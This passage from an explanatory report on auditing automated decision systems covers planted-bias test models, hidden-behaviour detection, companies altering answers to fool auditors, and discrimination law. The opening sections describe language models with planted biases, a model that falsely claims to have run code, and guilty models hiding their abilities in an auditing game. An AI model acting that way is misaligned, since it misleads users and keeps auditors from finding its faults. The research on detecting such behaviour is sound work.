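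Their paper also introduces test models closer to what most decision audits examine. Each answers medical questions with a planted bias. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third recommends low doses for Asian patients. Again, an automated auditor's success in finding these biases varied with how well the models had kept their other abilities.

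Auditors can also test a method on behaviours that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. They tried this on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the effect of full training for this behaviour, and 0% for two behaviours it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

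The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. But Kane and colleagues chose those seven because they showed their behaviours clearly, and the study doesn't establish how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one wrongly. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, and the result doesn't reveal what triggers it. In principle, an auditor could use the method to check whether a lender's language model already tends to refuse people from certain postcodes, then use paired tests to look for the circumstances in which it does so.

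### Is access from outside enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access is insufficient, partly because internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only observe instances in which the model does or doesn't do this. Showing that the model's internal calculations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it won't adjust its answers to their politics.

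This is a sound argument about what internal access could offer. In practice, the auditor would train a classifier to read the user's politics from the system's internal calculations, and if it fails, the classifier may just be poor. The auditing games so far have mostly tested whether internal tools help to find faults, not whether they can rule faults out.

Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum, but they point out that queries work the same way on any kind of system and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. AuditBench seems to support them, since the best tools there worked from outside the model. But the outside access in AuditBench included more than most auditors of decisions get. Someone who fills in a lender's online form can't choose the first words of the model's reply or have it continue a document unless the lender provides a more direct connection to the model.

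In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, by contrast, internal tools and searches of the training data were key to the agents' success. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, tools and investigators all differed. AuditBench relied on a small investigator that often used its tools badly, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of presentation may matter less as investigators improve. Internal tools could then benefit the most, because their output is long and hard to interpret.

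The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game could examine the models' internal calculations from the start, although the game is sometimes cited as a failure of outside-only access. Those calculations gave them reason to suspect one of the guilty models, along with some innocent ones. Permission to train the models helped most. Training on a single worked answer to a test question restored the guilty models' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too.

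Casper and colleagues class training as a form of internal access, but a company can let outsiders train a model without giving them its parameters, and OpenAI already sells such a service. The company could also run an auditor's analysis of the model's internals on its own computers. Access therefore depends on which operations the auditor may perform, and there are options between a web form and a full copy of the model.

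For most audits of decisions, the experiments support asking first for a large number of queries and a direct connection to the model, then for the training data and permission to train the model. Internal tools are worth adding when queries are limited or the stated reasons can't be trusted. Of these tools, gradients have the strongest evidence so far. Auditors still need to check a lead from any of these sources against decisions, usually with a paired test.

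## When the audited organisation can tailor its answers

In the auditing games, investigators knew they were questioning the right model. A regulator auditing the invented lender cannot be sure of this, because the lender runs both the software that decides on applications and the channel through which the regulator submits test applications. If the lender recognises a test, it may answer it differently from a real application. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies usually know about a regulator's audit in advance or can easily detect it.

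Their main example comes from Reuters (2025), which reviewed internal Meta documents. The company runs a public library of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2024 Japanese regulators were searching it to see how well Meta dealt with scams. According to the documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. They wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, the searches found nothing for four days in a row.

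Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so this is not a clean case of giving regulators one answer and users another. Its spokesman told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about the deletions. But the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the scam advertisements on the platforms. Suppose 1,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 100 of them. Deleting those 100 does some good, but the regulators' count falls to zero while 900 scams keep running.

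Other discrepancies may have innocent causes. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, and company data that turned out to contain errors. If the answers an auditor receives don't match those given in ordinary use, there is a problem with the audit, but the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

### What a single channel cannot show

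In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who gets answers through only one channel cannot detect altered answers that satisfy the fairness test. ("Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair.) If no set of answers could pass the test, every company would fail and the audit would be pointless. But if some set could pass, an honest company with a fair system might have given exactly those answers, so an auditor who receives them can't tell whether they were altered.

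Suppose the lender's software would approve 600 of 1,000 test applications from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, but the lender gives the auditor answers showing 600 and 580 approvals. The auditor calculates a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 15. Submitting ten times as many applications would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

The result applies only if the altered answers are consistent with each other, since a company that gave different answers for the same file might reveal the manipulation. An audit that finds discrimination is still credible, because companies have little reason to make themselves look worse. If an audit finds none, that may reflect only the answers the company gave auditors, not how it makes its actual decisions.

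### A second source

The proof no longer applies once the auditor has evidence which the company could not alter for the audit. For example, a regulator auditing a lender could collect decision letters from real applicants, resubmit their applications through the audit channel and compare the decisions. If the lender normally gives the same file the same answer and hasn't updated its software in the meantime, a different decision means that the audit channel isn't using the same system that customers face.

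However, two sources rarely match perfectly. In the main test by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the audit channel included each person's sex, but the second source gave only a first name. Guesses based on the name were right 94.2% of the time. The wrong guesses produce mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor has to work out how many to expect.

With 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches on average (127 × 0.058), and more than 12 less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore treat 13 or more as evidence of altered answers. If the company has altered a share γ of the answers, a mismatch occurs when the guess is right and the answer altered, or when the guess is wrong and the answer genuine. The expected rate is

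γ × 0.942 + (1 − γ) × 0.058

For γ = 0.32, this is 34%, or about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons. That is far enough above 12 to make detection almost certain, yet the paper reports a 70% chance of detection. The simulated company altered answers for only one group, so the altered share of all comparisons was probably below 32%, which may explain part of the difference. The simulation supports the general method, but an auditor should not assume that 127 comparisons are enough.

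The auditor also has to estimate the error rate of the guesses independently. If the company supplies that rate and overstates it, the auditor will mistake altered answers for ordinary mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare this requirement to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of the companies they audit. They also recommend separate verdicts on fairness and honesty, because discriminating and concealing discrimination call for different legal responses.

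### Answers the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't observe ordinary use may still know what many of the answers should be. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor with a private set of correctly labelled cases, such as posts that a content-moderation system ought to allow. The auditor submits these cases and counts the answers that differ from the labels. An organisation that alters its answers to look fair will often make some of them wrong, so an unusually high number of errors is suspicious.

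What counts as unusual depends on how difficult the task is. If the best available models are wrong in 15% of cases, the auditor has to tolerate about that many errors. A company whose real model is wrong in only 10% of cases can then alter some answers unnoticed. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, depending on how many errors the auditor tolerated. For recognising smiles, a fairly easy task, the gap a company could hide fell to zero as the auditor submitted more cases. In the other three settings, companies could still hide some of the gap even in audits of up to 5,000 cases.

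The auditor has to keep the labels private, because a company that knew them could choose answers that were both fair and close enough to the labels. The method also fails when the correct labels show no gap between groups, since the company can then make its answers more equal without moving them further from the labels. The theory assumes that an honest company's model always stays within the auditor's error limit. In practice, an honest company with a poor model could exceed it, so exceeding the limit doesn't by itself prove deceit.

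For the invented lender, the obvious label is whether a borrower repaid, but nobody knows this for applicants whom every lender refused. The method therefore suits content moderation better than lending.

### Planting check queries

An auditor who knows the true answers to a few queries can mix these check queries in with the rest. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of them exposes an alteration as

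1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check query. Each check query has a probability of qm/n of hitting an altered answer, so all k of them miss with probability (1 − qm/n)^k.

Suppose an audit has 400 queries, 200 from each group, and 20 of them are check queries that the company can't recognise, so q is 1. Changing one answer shifts one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changes can hide a gap one point over the legal limit.

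| Excess gap hidden | Answers altered | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 10% |
| 5 points | 10 | 40% |
| 20 points | 40 | 88% |

Check queries therefore expose large deceptions much more reliably than small ones. They also work badly when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 queries came from group B, the organisation could shift that group's approval rate by 5 points by altering two answers, and the chance of detecting this would be 10% instead of 40%.

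Using 100 check queries instead of 20 would raise the chance of detecting two alterations only to about 39%, and each query requires a known answer. That answer should be the one the system gives to ordinary users. If it is just the correct answer, an ordinary error by the system will look like an alteration. Based on the formula, auditors could also improve detection by making the company alter a larger share of its answers to pass.

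### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues try to do this by hiding the audit's queries in a larger set. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that commits it to those answers. The auditor then draws a random sample of the cases and reads the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without the owner learning which ones.

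To be confident of passing, the company now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, not just the answers that the auditor will count. It also needs a margin in case the auditor's sample happens to show a larger gap than the whole set. Godinot and colleagues used their formulas to estimate the effect for a company that wants to hide half of its gap. The table gives results for audits with 50 check queries, of which the company recognises one in five.

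| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS records, by sex | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS records, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

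The company has to alter about four times as many answers, but in a set twice as large, so the altered share only doubles. Detection depends on that share. Twenty perfectly disguised check queries have an 88% chance of finding an altered answer when 40 of 400 are altered, but only a 33% chance when 40 of 2,000 are. Hiding the queries helps in these examples because the simulated company has no safe margin, so it removes its whole gap instead of half.

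The benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. The proof shows how many alterations would be enough for the company to pass with high probability, but not that a company making fewer would fail. A company willing to take a greater risk of failing might alter a smaller share. The last row also shows that hidden queries help little when the gap is tiny and one group is small. They take little time, though, since looking up one answer in a one-gigabyte database took about an eighth of a second.

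### From the audited model to the one in use

Even if every answer in an audit is genuine, the company may use a different model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the gap between groups could widen if the new model only has to agree with the old one on the audited cases. The largest possible increase is at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, B is the number of cases audited, and s is the size of the larger group.

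Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B. Reversing any of group A's 400 refusals or group B's 500 approvals would widen the gap, so N is 900. After an audit of 300 cases, the gap could still grow by (900 − 300)/1,000, or 60 percentage points, even if the auditor picked the 300 most useful cases.

This is a worst case, since a lender that made such changes would lose a lot of money. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases in experiments with ordinary types of model. Larger audits reduced the increases but did not eliminate them. Resubmitting a fixed set of applications can reveal an ordinary update, but it would not help here if the company knew which applications were in the set.

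One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could prove that the model making today's decisions is the one the auditor examined, while keeping its parameters secret. Godinot and colleagues describe related designs for proving that a company trained a decision tree fairly, for auditing a model without seeing it or its data, and for certifying fairness on the data a system receives in use. The last comes closest to solving the problem Verma and colleagues raised, because it covers decisions made after the audit. Special hardware can also protect the audit from tampering, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

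### Audits shared among several auditors

Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups may each have too few realistic cases to audit a system alone. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these organisations work together by sharing only how many cases they submitted from each group and how many decisions were favourable. The danger is that an auditor secretly working for the audited company could report invented numbers.

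Taking the median of the auditors' results would limit the influence of extreme reports, but an honest auditor with unusual cases can also produce an extreme report. Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor who draws cases at random from a fixed collection should report similar rates each time. Every report after an auditor's first gets a weight of

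1 / (1 + S)²

where S is how many standard deviations it differs from the auditor's own record, up to a maximum of 8. A report one standard deviation away counts for a quarter of its normal weight. If an auditor's record shows favourable decisions in half of a group's cases, and the next report shows them in all 150, the difference is about 12 standard deviations. The report then gets the minimum weight of 1/81.

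They simulated audits of a language model that guessed people's occupations from biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without protection, the unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits. Using the median reduced this to 24%, and the new weighting reduced it to 3%. The remaining failures all occurred when the true gap was 6.3 points and the limit was 5, so a small error was enough to change the verdict.

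These results assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other and that the company answers auditors' queries as it would anyone else's. Sharing an audit therefore doesn't overcome the limits of a single channel, although a company may find it harder to recognise queries from many ordinary organisations than from one regulator.

### What each defence requires

The defences differ considerably in how much they ask of the company.

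| Defence | What it requires | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with ordinary use | Access to decisions that ordinary users receive, but no help from the company | Informal comparisons of real platforms; the statistical test only in simulation |
| Known correct answers | Query access and a private set of labelled cases | Experiments |
| Hidden queries | Power to make the company answer a large set of cases and follow the protocol | Proof of concept |
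| Zero-knowledge proofs | The company's active cooperation and possibly a lot of computing | Awaiting adoption, according to the 2025 paper on prior knowledge |
| Shared audit | Several approved auditors with query access | Simulation |

The two-source paper, which has since been revised, cites real examples of such comparisons. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data channel and its public interface, and others found inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. Researchers would not have found either problem through the official channel alone.

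Garcia Bourrée and colleagues criticise the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act for focusing on special audit channels and not addressing auditors' access to public interfaces. They also say that regulation does not currently support zero-knowledge proofs. An auditor without special powers can still collect decisions from ordinary users, and would do best to start before the company learns of the audit.

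## How law treats inference from unexplained decisions

An auditor can report that the evidence is inconclusive, but a court still has to decide the case. If the evidence leaves a fact in doubt, the court decides against the party with the burden of proof, meaning the party that had to prove that fact. Claimants normally have to prove what they allege, which is hard for someone who was told only that they were refused. Courts and legislators have responded partly by shifting the burden to the decision-maker and partly by giving people a right to reasons.

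### An opaque pay system

The leading European case on shifting the burden of proof is the European Court of Justice's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), usually called Danfoss after the employer. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew their total pay but not how the company had applied these criteria.

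A union sued on behalf of two women, showing that men in their grades earned more on average. It lost in 1985 because the figures covered too few people. It then brought a second case using pay data for 157 workers from 1982 to 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average.

The court reasoned that women in such a system could compare only average pay, so they could never enforce their right to equal pay if they had to prove more than a difference in averages. It ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. To do this, the employer must reveal how it applied its criteria.

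The court did not say how many employees are enough, and it did not require a significance test. Whether a gap of 6.85% would pass such a test depends on how much individual pay varied. If half of the 157 workers were women, z would be about 2.9 if pay typically differed from the average by 15%, but 1.7 if it typically differed by 25%, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The employer's defence depended on the criterion. If "flexibility" meant quality of work and women systematically got less for it, the court would conclude that the employer had misapplied the criterion, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If "flexibility" meant willingness to work varying hours, the employer could justify it by showing that such willingness mattered for the particular job. The employer could justify a training criterion in the same way, but seniority needed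 no special justification.

In its summary of a later equal-pay case, the Czech government office, Úřad vlády ČR, describes Danfoss as an exception to the general rule. Workers can also shift the burden of proof under a more transparent pay system, but they have to show that a distinction the employer made adversely affected one sex.

### When the employer refuses to answer

A rejected job applicant usually has no pay figures to compare. *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2012, concerned a software developer of Russian origin who applied twice for the same advertised job. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin.

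EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The EU Court of Justice held that Meister, a rejected applicant, was not entitled to the information she wanted, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could be one of those facts. According to Thompsons' *Selection for interview*, the German court also had to consider the company's admission that her expertise matched the advertisement. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

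An employer's refusal to explain a decision is weak evidence of discrimination if honest employers refuse nearly as often. If 90% of employers that discriminated would refuse, and 80% of those that had not, a refusal multiplies the odds of discrimination by only about 1.1. But counting refusals against employers also has a practical purpose, because otherwise they could defeat claims simply by saying nothing.

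### The right to an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a more direct way to learn the basis of a decision made by software, because it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate.

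The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

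The woman refused by the invented lender would learn from such an explanation that she would have got the loan with an unlisted postcode, but not if only her missed payment had been removed. An auditor with query access could check both claims. This right covers only automated decisions. A 2023 ruling extended it to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily, but it would probably not cover the shortlists in Barcelona, because staff chose them.

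Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers significant decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right was due to start on 2 August 2026. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone the Act's duties for these systems until December 2027, and the change became law in July. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant might argue that it already applies. But the article depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so in practice it will probably not take effect before December 2027.

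### Two kinds of discrimination claim in the US

National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes the two theories under which claimants have sued employers for over fifty years. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact is the use of a neutral practice, such as a test, that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended.

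In an individual case of disparate treatment, a rejected applicant can begin by showing that they belonged to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer kept looking for someone else. If the court believes this evidence and the employer gives no reason, the applicant wins. Silence hurts the employer more here than it did in Meister. But if the employer states a lawful reason, the applicant must prove that the real reason was discrimination. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, courts may infer discrimination from a false reason but don't have to. This caution makes sense for learned systems because their operators can give a false reason in good faith.

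Statistics can also help prove intent. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Texas county had summoned 870 people for grand juries over eleven years. About 79% of the county's population was Mexican-American, so random selection would have summoned about 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of 12. The county summoned 339, 29 standard deviations too few. The burden shifted to the state, which offered no testimony from the people who had chosen the jurors, and it lost. The Supreme Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation in large samples. In hiring cases, the comparison should be with people qualified for the job, not the whole population.

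A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the usual steps.

| Step | Who has the burden | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
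| 3 | Claimant | The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact |

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a University of Miami law review article, adds that the impact at step 1 must be statistically significant. The claimant must also identify which practice caused it, and an overall hiring gap cannot show whether the cause was the software, the recruiters or who applied. But the statute allows a claimant to treat the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

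### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not allow a lender to say only that someone failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

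The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff. Suppose the invented lender does this for the woman it refused.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cutoff | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| Years at address | 12 | 8 | None |
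| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| Listed postcode | −15 | −4 | 11 |

By this method, her postcode is the main reason, so a letter citing only the missed payment would break the rule. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the result, so she would learn less than she would under C-203/22.

According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had published guidance stating that using a complex or opaque model does not excuse a lender from giving accurate and specific reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew its guidance.

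### A secret score in a criminal case

Criminal defendants have had less success in getting explanations. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because their calculation was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used, and because the score had not determined the sentence.

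Checking the inputs would not have shown Loomis how much each one counted. He also objected that COMPAS took account of sex, and the two sides disagreed about how it did so. The court nevertheless put the burden on him to show that the judge had relied on sex, and found that he had not. In Danfoss, by contrast, the employer bore the burden of proof because its pay system was not transparent.

The Wisconsin court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rely on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how they classify minority offenders. Requiring other reasons is a weak protection, because a judge influenced by a score can usually find other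 reasons for the same sentence, just as Zhou and Joachims' simulated decision-maker could justify most of its decisions.

### The 2026 memo on disparate impact

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, the US executive branch's legal adviser, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The guidelines contain the four-fifths threshold. In the office's view, a disparate impact should lead to liability only if it strongly suggests intentional discrimination.

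The office would make all three steps of a claim harder for the claimant. Employers would only have to show that a practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements were job-related. Claimants would have to show clearly that the practice itself caused the gap. They would also have to identify an alternative that was equally effective, including in cost.

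The main argument for this change is that the threat of liability pushes employers to base decisions on race. The office's example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better, and then lost a discrimination case in the Supreme Court. City Journal's *The Justice Department Restores Equality* argues that employers can almost never meet the usual standard of business necessity, although employers have won many such cases. Reason's *DOJ Says Equal Opportunity Officials Pressured Employers Into Race-Based Discrimination* (2026) adds that the Commission's rules discouraged aptitude tests, which had given talented young people without degrees a way into good jobs.

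In a reply, the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose. They defend disparate impact doctrine as a way to stop employers from excluding groups arbitrarily and without justification. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) carries the abstract of their reply.

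The statute's wording supports the critics on the burden of proof. It requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity, a requirement Congress wrote in 1991 to overturn a Supreme Court ruling that had left the burden of persuasion with the claimant. The worker has to offer an alternative only if the employer has justified its practice (National Women's Law Center, 2026), but the office would require one from every claimant. The office's concern about racial quotas is serious, but it doesn't show that Congress placed these burdens on claimants.

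Requiring proof of causation is easier to defend, since a gap in hiring can have many causes. But this proof is hard for an applicant to get, because they cannot run paired tests on an employer's software without the employer's cooperation or a court order.

Making intent the central question is a bigger problem for learned systems. A learned rule may penalise something that nobody chose to penalise, so there may be no intent to find, however large or unjustified the effect. The Manhattan Institute's *Disparate-Impact Reform in The Age of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing disparate-impact doctrine but keeping it for algorithms. A claimant would have to show that the software relied on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it turned job-related factors into proxies for protected attributes. An auditor could investigate both claims with query access and data on job performance,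 though judges would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable relationship.

The memo does not change the law that courts apply. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that private claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the memo binds. National Law Review says it binds all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the Commission.

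The Commission had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). So applicants have to bring these cases themselves. They may also have less evidence, since Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring for unintentional bias.

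### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case over hiring software shows that claimants can make progress without knowing how a system works. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. He alleged that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

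Workday says its customers make the decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found Workday was not an employment agency, but could plausibly be the employers' agent because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. If that is proved, Workday can be liable for its own part in the decisions.

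The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned an expanded complaint by Mobley and three other applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools there. She also allowed new allegations that the software could use signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. She dismissed one applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the applicants had added both without permission.

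At this stage, a court assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. The applicants still have to prove that the software caused a disparity. On 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge also refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

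### From an average to one decision

Even if the applicants prove a disparity, it won't show which of them the software rejected because of race, age or disability. Suppose an audit establishes that a system refuses 55% of Black applicants and would refuse only 40% of the same people if they were white. Race then accounts for at least 15 of every 55 refusals, or 27%. But a civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, and these figures alone don't show that for any particular person.

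If r is the actual refusal rate and s is the rate without the effect of race, the minimum share of refusals due to race is

(r − s) / r

This exceeds one half only if r is more than twice s. The true share can be higher, because some people may benefit from the same attribute, which offsets part of the harm in the average. In the earlier test with 1,000 pairs of job applications, the average effect accounts for 30 of the 465 refusals of applications with Black-sounding names, but a white-sounding name would have changed the result in 65.

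Even a large average effect may not prove a claim that requires intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. After controlling for other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants whose victims were white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

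Employment law sometimes lets courts presume why an individual applicant was rejected. Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once a court finds that an employer regularly discriminated on purpose, it presumes that each rejected applicant was a victim, and the employer has to prove a lawful reason for each rejection. Since 1991, a claimant alleging intentional discrimination has also been able to win by proving that race was one motivating factor, but the employer avoids paying damages if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway.

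When software made the decision, a court may be able to test that individual decision directly by ordering the invented lender to rerun the refused woman's application with a different postcode. Even if the system then approved her, she would have to prove that using her postcode was unlawful.
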